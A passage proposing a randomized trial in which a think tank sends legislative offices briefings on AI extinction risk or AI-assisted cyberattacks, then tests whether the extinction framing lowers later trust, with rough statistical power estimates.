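A think tank could run a trial on real offices using emails like the Schiffs'. It could invite half of the offices to a briefing on extinction from AI and the other half to one on AI-assisted cyberattacks, keeping the sender and the proposed law the same. State legislatures would be a better place to start than Congress because they have many more offices. If 10% normally respond, a trial with 7,300 offices would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 8%. With the 535 offices in Congress, the response rate would have to fall to about 4% for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

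A difference in responses would still be ambiguous, since some staffers might click on the extinction email because it amused them. The more informative step would come a few months later, when the think tank sent all the same offices an identical offer of help on an ordinary AI bill. The two groups would differ systematically only in what the think tank had told them before. If the offices that had received the extinction email accepted less often, the warning would have reduced their trust in the think tank.
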